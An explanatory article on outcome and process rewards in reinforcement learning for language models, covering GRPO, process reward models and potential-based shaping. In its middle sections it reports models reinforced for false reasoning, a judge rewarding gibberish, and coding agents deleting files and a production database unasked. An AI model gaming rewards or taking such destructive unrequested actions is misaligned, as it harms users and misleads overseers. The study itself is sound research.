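# Process and Outcome Rewards for Language Models When the Text Itself Is What People Use

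## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Outcome rewards and process rewards are scores that developers use to train language models. An outcome reward depends only on the end result, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. A process reward applies to the individual steps leading to that result. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, gets a score for how well it went, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

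A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until a special token marks the end of the response. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then to imitate example answers to questions. Reinforcement learning normally starts after that, when the model can already write fluent answers.

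### States, actions and rewards

The game of Go can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the position on the board and whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move. The player's *policy* gives each action a probability in each state. A *trajectory* is one whole game. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. In Go, it is 1 when the game ends in a win and 0 otherwise. The *return* from a move is the sum of the rewards from that move to the end of the game. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which in Go is the share of games won.

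In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, but many problems give rewards along the way. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. It switches a heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 at each time step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, so its return is the number of time steps the room is in that range. Problems of this kind often include a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces later rewards more than earlier ones.

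Two quantities derived from the return matter for training. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the current policy. For a Go position, it is the chance of winning. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state. If the policy wins from a position half the time, but wins 60% of the time after a particular move, that move has an advantage of 0.1.

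### Two ways to describe writing

In the token-level description, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the state is the entire text, not just the last token. If the text ends in "quick brown", for example, "brown" alone carries too little of the history to choose the next word. There is no opponent or chance event between moves, so the next state is the old text with the new token added. Unlike a stone on a board, that token may be something a person will read.

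In the response-level description, the prompt is the state, and the complete response is treated as a single action, without regard to its internal sequence, and earns a single reward. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandit in a casino, where each game consists of one pull and one payout.

Simple algebra connects the two. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi$ for the policy. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on what came before:

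$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.18. Let $R(x,y)$ be the score for the whole response. To turn this score into token-level rewards, we give the last token the reward $R(x,y)$ and every earlier token 0. The rewards along the trajectory then add up to $R(x,y)$, so scoring the whole response and rewarding its tokens this way define the same training objective (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

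Treating each token as an action allows different parts of a response to receive different rewards or advantages, whereas treating the whole response as one action gives it a single reward. In practice, the two approaches are mixed. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that in the classical method for learning from human preferences, the reward model scores whole responses, as in a bandit problem, while the optimiser works token by token. Discounting is also mostly dropped. Lambert explains that the score applies to the complete text, so there is no principled reason to give tokens less weight because of their position.

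An action can also be a unit between the token and the response. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat each line of a worked solution as one action. In conversations of several turns, the natural unit can be the turn. *SeeUPO*, a 2026 paper on training agents, describes each complete turn as an action and lets the environment's reply change the state. This makes the conversation a multi-step problem, whereas a single question would be a bandit problem.

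### Where the reward comes from

In Go the rules decide who won. For text, developers have to build the scorer, and they have three main ways to do it.

The oldest of these in wide use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score $r$ such that score differences predict the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

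$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Once the reward model fits the comparisons, developers freeze it and use its score as the reward for new responses that no person has seen. Because that score is only a stand-in for human judgement, they commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved.

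No reward model is necessary when a program can check the result. Lambert and his co-workers coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method. Lambert's example is a request for the sum of all primes below 20. The response lists the primes, adds them up and puts 77 inside a "boxed" command from mathematical typesetting. An *answer extractor*, here a simple pattern search, pulls out the 77. The program compares it with the stored answer and returns 1 for a match. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also accepts answers that are equivalent to the reference but written differently, and gives 0 to all others. For code, the check usually consists of unit tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs. Some developers require every test to pass, and others give credit in proportion to the number that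 pass.

When a task has no checkable answer and too few human ratings, a language model can grade the responses, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that gives the judge a question, two answers, and a list of qualities to consider, such as relevance, accuracy and depth. The judge must write a short explanation and then a verdict, without favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. Other prompts include a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for the response to meet. The grade can serve directly as a reward or replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

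### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

In one example problem, Ana buys four cinema tickets at 9 dollars each and pays with a 50-dollar note. She adds the change to 6 dollars she has at home and splits the total equally with her brother. How much does each get? The tickets cost 36 dollars, so the change is 14 dollars. Adding the 6 dollars makes 20, and each gets 10 dollars.

Suppose a model writes the following solution instead. It contains two slips that happen to cancel out.

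| Step | Does the final answer match? | Is this step valid in itself? | Are all steps so far correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 − 36 = 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 + 6 = 22 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 ÷ 2 = 10, so each gets 10 dollars | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward for this solution is 1 because the extractor finds 10, which matches the stored answer. A process reward credits some steps but not others. The solution also counts towards what Uesato and colleagues call *trace error*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

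The columns of the table can also serve as labels for training a scorer. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a network trained on the first column to take in a solution and predict whether its final answer will be right. It usually makes a prediction at every token or step, but it is called an *outcome* model because its labels come from the final answer. Training copies that one label to every position, so even the false step "50 − 36 = 16" is labeled 1. The answer check in RLVR is a fixed rule that needs the stored answer every time, whereas an ORM can give an estimate for a problem whose answer nobody has supplied. Lambert notes that some authors use the term more loosely, for any model that predicts whether a response is correct.

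A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. PRMs differ in what they measure, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of PRM produced it. Some learn whether a step is valid in itself, often with a neutral label between right and wrong. The PRM of Uesato and colleagues learned whether all the steps so far were correct, so every step after the first major mistake counted as wrong, including the correct addition in the third line above. Others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step, so an invalid step can still score well.

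Developers have to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions. The "valid in itself" column has an average of 0.5 and a minimum of 0, so the same labels can make this solution look half right or worthless, depending on which summary developers use.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The basic method for updating the network from a reward is called a policy gradient. It calculates which small change to the network's parameters would make a token more likely, then applies that change in proportion to the token's advantage, so the token becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

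That leaves the problem of estimating the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains a further network to predict the value at every token. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. For each prompt, the model being trained writes a group of $G$ responses, and a scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

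$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Every token in response $i$ then receives the same $A_i$.

With four responses, one of them correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token of the other three gets about −0.58. If three of the four are correct, tokens in the correct responses get +0.58 and those in the incorrect one get −1.73. A rare success or failure therefore changes the network most. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, in which a single success under a 0-or-1 reward would have an advantage of nearly 8. When all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the network learns nothing about that prompt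 from the group.

The full objective adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Clipping limits how far each batch can push the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token in a good response gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely, and a token in a bad response gets none once it has become 20% less likely. The last term is the KL penalty from RLHF, with strength $\beta$. Many developers of reasoning models now omit this penalty. Some also use a variant named Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation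 so that lopsided groups no longer get extra weight.

*VeriGate* (2026) observes that GRPO has no explicit mechanism for distinguishing between the steps of a response when the reward is 0 or 1 for the final answer. If Ana's flawed solution is in a group where most answers are wrong, its advantage is positive, and training raises the probability of everything in it, including "50 − 36 = 16".

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. A PRM scores every step of every response in the group, and the algorithm normalises all those scores together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. Suppose the PRM's scores match the "valid in itself" column, and half of all the steps in the group are valid. The mean and standard deviation are then 0.5, so a valid step normalises to +1 and an invalid one to −1. Ana's four steps become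 +1, −1, +1 and −1. Summing from each step to the end gives their tokens advantages of 0, −1, 0 and −1. The first step is correct, but its tokens get an advantage of 0 because the sum includes the errors after it.

### Hidden reasoning

Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 brought RLVR to prominence, many language models write at length before they answer. In an example from Lambert, R1 is asked for a short poem about a goldfish. Before the poem, it writes several paragraphs of planning between a pair of markers, with images of bowls and sunlight, a possible rhyme scheme, and a reminder to avoid clichés. On hard problems, the text before the response can run to thousands of tokens. This text is the model's *hidden reasoning*, or private chain of thought, and the user normally does not read it in full.

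The *path* is everything the model writes or does between receiving a task and stopping, and the *product* is the part of the path, or of its results, that the user receives and uses. For the goldfish request, the planning and the poem are both part of the path, but only the poem is the product. GRPO does not distinguish between path and product by itself. It treats each hidden token as an action like any other, and when the reward comes from checking the final answer, the planning, the visible explanation and the answer all receive the same advantage.

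## When the path matters in its own right

A program that uses a language model to add the primes below 20 keeps only the 77 from the response, whereas a person who asks for a poem about a goldfish reads the whole poem.

The answer extractor makes this difference exact. Let $\tau$ be a path, $g$ the extractor and $g(\tau)$ the answer it picks out. An outcome reward has the form

$$R(\tau) = f(g(\tau))$$

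where $f$ scores the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, write the answer check in RLVR in this form. Two paths with the same extracted answer always tie, whatever else they contain.

Now let $u(\tau)$ be the value of the path to the user. The path matters in its own right when there are two paths with

$$g(\tau_1) = g(\tau_2) \quad \text{but} \quad u(\tau_1) \neq u(\tau_2)$$

Something that $g$ discards then belongs to the product. No choice of $f$ can repair the loss, because $f$ receives only what $g$ kept.

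Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model that learned from final answers alone. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It multiplied 3 by 2, then 6 by 2, to get the correct answer, 12, but wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers picked this solution because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often models write such solutions. But an extractor that keeps only the 12 cannot distinguish it from a clear explanation.

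### Boards and texts

The final position in Go doesn't show much of the path that led to it. Suppose Black plays at point A, White at B and Black at C. If Black had started with C and finished with A, the same three stones would be on the board and White would still be next to move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, uses the standard term "transpositions" for positions that players can reach by different sequences of moves. A map of all the positions in a game with transpositions is a graph whose branches can rejoin. Without transpositions, the map is a tree, with only one path between any two positions.

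Text forms a tree because each token is added to the end of everything before it, so two different sequences of tokens never reach the same state. In *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, Siboni (2026) calls such processes history-injective because the current state identifies the history that produced it. A robot arm lacks this property because many motions can bring its joints into the same configuration. Agents that use tools still produce a tree, because the tools' outputs become part of the text.

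The probability that a response begins with a particular text is a single product of token probabilities, while the probability of reaching a Go position is the sum of the probabilities of all the move orders that lead to it. If the two orders above have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the position has a probability of 0.08, and nobody can tell from the board which order occurred.

In real games, the history of play can matter as well as the current board. Go's ko and superko rules forbid players to repeat earlier positions, so two boards that look the same can allow different moves (*A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table*, 2022). Chess players need even more history, including whether the king has moved and how often a position has occurred. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an attempt to save computation by sharing results between transpositions, which are different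 move orders that reach the same position. Most of the apparent transpositions no longer qualified once the program required all the relevant history to match. With an untrained network and 10,000 searches, sharing avoided only 0.18% of the network's evaluations.

Whether a process forms a tree therefore depends on what the state includes. Go would form a tree too if each state included every move so far. But players can work out who won from the final position, plus captured stones under some rules, without knowing the order of play.

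With text, the final state is the complete record, so any function of the path is also a function of the final state. A reward given only once, after the last token, can therefore still depend on the whole path. This makes when to give a reward a separate design choice from how much of the path it depends on. For example, the reward model in RLHF and a check on a boxed answer both return one number at the end, but the reward model's score depends on the whole response, while the result of the check depends on only a few characters.

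A judgement of a whole text can carry information about its parts. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on summaries of Reddit posts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons of whole responses without a separate reward model. Nobody labelled individual tokens for the model. The researchers then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed two facts, raising the salary from 38k to 250k and turning an entry-level position into a management one. They used the trained model to calculate an implied reward for each token. In this single example, the tokens in the two false statements stood out, while the rest kept similar values.

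### Four solutions to one problem

Under GRPO, giving different paths the same reward affects what the model learns. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem. Two reach the right answer by sound steps, one reaches it despite an error, and one reaches a wrong answer.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward if soundness is also required | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sound | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
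| Right and sound | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Right but flawed | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

As with Ana's cinema tickets, the outcome reward reinforces the flawed solution just as strongly as the sound ones. *ContextRL* (2026) includes a real example that may belong in the third row. Given a picture of two pairs of magnets, a model wrongly described two facing south poles as a north pole facing a south pole, concluded that they attract, and still chose the correct option, B.

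Requiring soundness changes the flawed solution's advantage from positive to negative, but it gives that solution the same reward as the wrong one. A grader could instead give the flawed solution half marks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, for which the advantages are about +0.91, +0.91, −0.30 and −1.51. Training still discourages the flawed solution, but much less strongly than the wrong one.

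If all four solutions reach the right answer but one has flawed reasoning, the outcome rewards are equal and every advantage is 0. Rewarding soundness as well gives the flawed solution an advantage of −1.73. Groups like this become more common as a model improves, and an outcome reward alone doesn't correct the flawed solutions in them.

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a related complaint about wrong turns and called learning from a single final score "sucking supervision through a straw". If three of a hundred attempts at a maths problem succeed, GRPO gives every token in those three an advantage of about +5.7, including any wrong turns. Part of the problem is noise that more attempts would reduce, because a wrong turn that lowers the chance of success appears more often in failed attempts, but more attempts would not help with a false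 sentence that doesn't affect the answer.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters in practice. For models that answer questions about images, training on outcomes alone raised the share of correct answers. But the share of answers that were both correct and supported by their reasoning stayed at about 47%, because correct answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more frequent. Training that also ranked the correct solutions to each problem against one another raised this second share to about 55%.

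Liu and colleagues saw a similar gap in text. When they trained a model with eight billion parameters on final answers, its average accuracy on four maths and science tests rose from 40% to 56%, while the share of its steps that a judge model labelled useful rose from 55% to 57%. With a different set of training problems, accuracy reached 54% and the useful share 60%. The steps improved somewhat, but far less than the answers. The small differences are hard to interpret because the labels come from another model.

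### Five tasks

The definition refers to a user, so whether the path matters in its own right depends on what the user does with the result, as well as on the kind of task.

| Task | What a plausible extractor keeps | What else the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| An integer that a program looks up | The integer | Nothing, apart from speed and cost |
| A worked solution for a pupil | The final answer | The visible steps |
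| An essay | No obvious candidate | The whole text |
| A tutoring conversation | The pupil's score on a later test | The conversation itself |
| A bug fix by a coding agent | Whether the patch passes the tests | The state of everything else the agent could change |

The integer is the closest of these to Go. Suppose an accounting program asks a model how many invoices are overdue, reads "14" and discards the rest. Any two responses that contain the 14 are interchangeable, except that one may take longer to write and cost more. Uesato and colleagues extend this to people, for whom final-answer accuracy is a fairly complete measure if they can confirm the answer with a quick look. If they can't, a correct answer may not be enough. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering, in which users could hardly rely on an answer without seeing its sources.

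A pupil learns from the steps of a solution, so checking only the final answer gives little protection. A teacher who knows the right answer can easily reject every solution that ends in the wrong number, but a solution that reaches the right number by a false step will pass. The steps of a mathematical proof can matter in the same way when people want to learn from it as well as know that the theorem is true.

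An essay has no boxed answer to extract and grade. Grading only its thesis or word count wouldn't be enough, because many bad essays share both with a good one. The model's private notes before the essay are different, because the reader normally never sees them.

In tutoring, the obvious outcome to measure is how the pupil does on a test the next day. Two conversations could produce the same mark even if one of them humiliated the pupil or drilled the answers without explaining them. If users instead rate their satisfaction at the end, an assistant could learn to get better ratings by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, a hypothetical case described by Uesato and colleagues.

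A coding agent writes text but also acts on something like a board. Many different sequences of commands can produce the same patch, and if the patch were their only effect, the user would have little reason to care which sequence the agent ran. But commands often have other effects. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs in copies of real software projects and looked for eleven kinds of failure, most of them unrequested changes. One agent, smolagents running OpenAI's GPT-5, failed 9.5% of the code-writing tasks. In 50.5% of all the code-writing tasks, it altered the written description of the function, which it was supposed to preserve. So in at least 41% of the tasks, it did the job but also changed the description.

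Altering a description is a minor violation, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in only 2.2% of the same tasks. But in the file-management tasks, the GPT-5 agent deleted at least one file without being asked 24% of the time. These are 2025 models, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a more recent case. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, said in April 2026 that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. A test suite for a patch would not normally detect any of these actions.

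Whether the path matters can also depend on who uses the run. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which a coding agent's patch passed the tests. They classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", with problems such as blind retries, edits that broke working code again, or no attempt to verify the result. Someone who only wants the bug fixed loses little from a few blind retries. But developers also collect successful runs to train other agents, and they then use the entire run, retries included.

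The 10.7% figure warrants some caution because it depends on a composite score and a cut-off that the researchers chose, and it ranges from 0.5% to 23.2% across individual models. Part of the score measures resemblance to other successful runs on the same task, so an unusual but sensible approach could lose points.

### AlphaGo and human feedback

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy (2024) used Go to argue that chatbot training at the time barely counted as reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players, learned from winning and losing. Karpathy imagined training it with human feedback instead. People would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they preferred. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to predict their preferences, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions the model scored highly.

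Karpathy expected this to lead nowhere interesting. A position that people like may not be a winning one, and training would soon find strange positions, unlike any that people had compared, that the reward model scored highly by accident. He saw both problems in language models. Their reward models measure what looks good to raters, and a model trained too much against one may start to answer with strings such as "The the the the the".

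The complaint about taste fits some tasks much better than others. Spectators' opinions don't affect who wins a game of Go or what a sum of primes comes to. But the main purpose of a joke is to be found funny, so readers' judgement of the whole text is close to the real goal. The two can still differ, since a rater who compares two summaries in a minute can miss an error that later misleads someone. Karpathy's examples of tasks without an objective reward include summarising an article, telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python. The last seems out of place, because tests can check much of what matters in translated code.

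The worry about accidental high scores applies wherever a network does the scoring. Karpathy told Patel about a case in which a language model judged solutions to maths problems and the rewards suddenly jumped to nearly perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge rated them as certainly correct. One can add such strings to the judge's training data, but Karpathy expected the new judge to have other weak spots.

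Karpathy also wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. That changed quickly for tasks with checkable answers. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), named RLVR as the major new stage of training in 2025, with maths and code puzzles as the examples. Unlike the joke and the summary, both give a program something to extract and check.

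### Beautiful games and richer outcomes

The path can matter in games too. Some chess tournaments award a prize for the most brilliant game. A teacher may play against a pupil to demonstrate a weakness, without caring who wins, and the designer of a computer opponent may want it to make the sort of mistakes people make. In each case, two games with the same result can differ in value, so the path matters by the definition above.

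That is correct, so games and text can each fall on either side of the boundary. Only the result matters in Go played just to win, as with the overdue invoices, but the path also matters in a teaching game, as with the pupil's worked solution. Games and text still differ in practice. Rewarding brilliant play requires a record of the moves, because the final board does not contain it, while the finished text of an essay already contains everything needed to reward a good argument.

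If the finished text contains the whole path, we can formally call the text the outcome by letting $g$ return its input unchanged. Then $f(g(\tau)) = f(\tau)$, so every reward on the path is an outcome reward, and $g$ no longer forces any two different paths to receive the same reward.

The drawback is that "outcome reward" now covers both a check on two digits and a careful reading of an essay, which pose quite different problems for a developer. The original question also remains, now as a question of how much of the path $g$ has to keep. Any two paths with the same $g(\tau)$ must be worth the same to the user. The accounting program needs one number, the pupil needs the visible solution, and the owner of a software project needs the patch together with the state of the files, databases and backups within the agent's reach. A temporary file that the agent created and then removed can usually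 be left out.

The distinction is still useful here because keeping more of the path generally requires a different kind of scorer. Uesato and colleagues suggest generally using outcome feedback where developers have a "reliable and complete" measure of success, and process feedback elsewhere. Measures often have one of these qualities without the other. Comparing a boxed number with the stored answer is about as reliable as scoring gets, but it is badly incomplete for a pupil who reads the whole solution. A judge model that reads the whole solution can cover everything the pupil will read, but it may still give "dhdhdhdh" a high score.

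Developers can combine process and outcome rewards. In one stage of their method, Liu and colleagues give a solution a reward of 0 if its final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, a judge model's assessment of the steps determines the reward. Even if the judge would wrongly approve the steps, a solution with a wrong answer gets no reward.

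## Two different purposes of rewarding steps

Developers reward the steps of a solution for two reasons. One is to help a model find the right answer sooner, because a single score at the end of a long solution gives it little to learn from. The other is to favour some ways of reaching the answer over others. The two are easy to confuse because the model gets a number after every step in both cases. But rewards meant only to help the search should not change how finished solutions are ranked, whereas rewards meant to favour some paths have to change that ranking.

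A *shaping reward* is an extra reward meant to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. It can only serve the search.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding steps can easily change the best behaviour by accident. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions. The move that reaches the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. Suppose a developer adds 3 to the reward for each of those other moves that goes towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so a program can gain 1 per round trip by moving back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

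Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let the potential rise by 3 with each position nearer the goal, and let $\gamma$ be 1. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, the same as without the added reward.

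Training on text mostly does without discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ is the relevant case there too. Let $s_0$ be the prompt, $s_1$ the text after the first step, and $s_T$ the finished response. The extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The method also requires a potential of 0 for every finished response. The sum is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, and a response with outcome reward $R$ earns $R - \Phi(s_0)$ in total. The prompt alone determines $\Phi(s_0)$, so all responses to it lose the same amount and their order stays the same.

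The problem about Ana's cinema tickets shows how this affects an unsound solution. That solution gets her change wrong, then reaches the right answer through a second mistake. Suppose the potential is the chance of reaching the right answer, which is 0.5 given only the prompt.

| Step | Potential after it (sound) | Reward (sound) | Potential after it (flawed) | Reward (flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
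| Cost of the tickets | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Change from 50 dollars | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Adding the money at home | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each one's share, with the outcome reward of 1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Total | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

The flawed solution loses 0.5 for the wrong change and regains it on the last line, where the false division "22 ÷ 2 = 10" earns 0.9, more than any other step in either solution.

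A potential that measures soundness directly would not help. Suppose it is 1 while every step so far is correct and 0 after the first error. The sound solution gets a reward of 0 for each of its first three steps, and on the last step the drop in potential from 1 to 0 cancels the outcome reward of 1. The flawed solution gets a reward of -1 at the wrong change and 1 at the end, so both solutions total 0.

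The cancellation depends on the final potential being zero. Every successful bicycle ride ends in the same state, the goal, but each finished response is a different state, so a developer could let the sound response keep a final potential of 1 while the flawed one has 0. The sound response would then earn a total of 1 and the flawed one 0. But this amounts to adding a soundness score to the outcome reward, which changes the objective.

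Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy look best, unless the developer knows more about the task. Klassen adds that potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the extra rewards is nearly optimal without them.

Shaping can give a learner a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that store estimates of how good each action is, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates. GRPO stores no such estimates. If a developer adds up the shaped rewards of each response before computing the group's advantages, $-\Phi(s_0)$ cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, and the shaping has no effect. It can help only if the algorithm credits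 steps separately. A step then gets $R - \Phi(s_t)$ for everything from that point on, which measures how much better or worse the solution turned out than expected when the model began the step.

### Labels from judges and labels from completions

To use any of this on text, a developer needs a way to score partial solutions, such as a PRM, which learns from labels. Uesato and colleagues, and later Lightman and colleagues, had people judge whether steps were correct. A language model can do the same job more cheaply. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate steps as good, neutral or bad, and a good step had to be logical and relevant as well as correct.

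Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without a judge. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimate it by trial runs, a technique called Monte Carlo estimation. The procedure cuts a solution off after the step in question. A second model, the completer, then finishes it $N$ times, and a program compares the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the stored answer $a^*$. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

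$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

If five of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.625. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 270,000 to harder problems from the MATH dataset.

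Their PRM helped models find correct answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward after every step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM as the only source of reward, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. These figures measure only final answers, so they are evidence that the model got better at finding answers, but they don't show whether its solutions became sounder.

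Later methods mostly reduce the computation needed to label steps or make the labels finer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search for the first error. The completer starts from the middle of a solution. If any completion reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise it searches the first half. A solution of 16 steps then needs about four rounds of completions instead of 16. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains directly on the percentage of completions that succeed. *AutoPSV* (2024) replaces the completions with a network trained on final answers, and marks an error where the network's confidence score for a right answer drops by more than a threshold.

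### Why a false step can get a good label

All these automatic labels estimate how likely the final answer is to be right, given what the model has written so far. A false step lowers that chance only if the completer fails to recover from it. After "50 − 36 = 16", a completer that checks its work will often correct the change to 14 dollars and reach the right answer, so the false step gets nearly the same label as the true one. A valid step can also get a label of 0 if it begins a long algebraic route that the completer always gets wrong.

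Hard labels have an extra problem. They mark a step as correct if even one completion reaches the right answer, so sampling more completions makes a wrong step more likely to be labeled correct. Suppose the completer recovers from a certain error 10% of the time. With four completions, the chance of mislabeling that step is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. With eight it is 57%, and with 16, the default in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, it is 81%.

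Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared the results with the automatic labels. With four completions, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps, but accuracy fell as they added more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels came closer to the human ones as $N$ grew. Larger completers also gave better labels, probably because a weak completer often fails even after a correct step. So on these short problems, the chance of success was a decent proxy for a step's correctness. It may be a worse one for models that are good at catching their own mistakes, because they can recover from a wrong step and still succeed.

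*Math-Shepherd* itself contains a false step with a high score, in an example meant to show the PRM at its best. An exam question asks for the thirteenth term of a sequence that starts at 18, changes by the same amount $d$ each time, and has the same sum for its first six terms as for its first seven. The PRM picked a solution from 256 candidates, and Wang and colleagues present it as the correct one. Its second step gives the sum of the first six terms as $108 + 30d$, but the sum is $108 + 15d$. The PRM scored this step 0.85 out of 1. The solution still reaches the right answer, −18, as it would if its sum of seven terms also had an extra $15d$, because the two errors would cancel. One example can't show how often the PRM gives false steps high scores, but a pupil who copied this solution would have a mistake in their working.

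### Paying for progress

The developer chooses what a score measures and, separately, how to turn it into a reward. The simplest way is to use the score itself as the reward after every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this can fail even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

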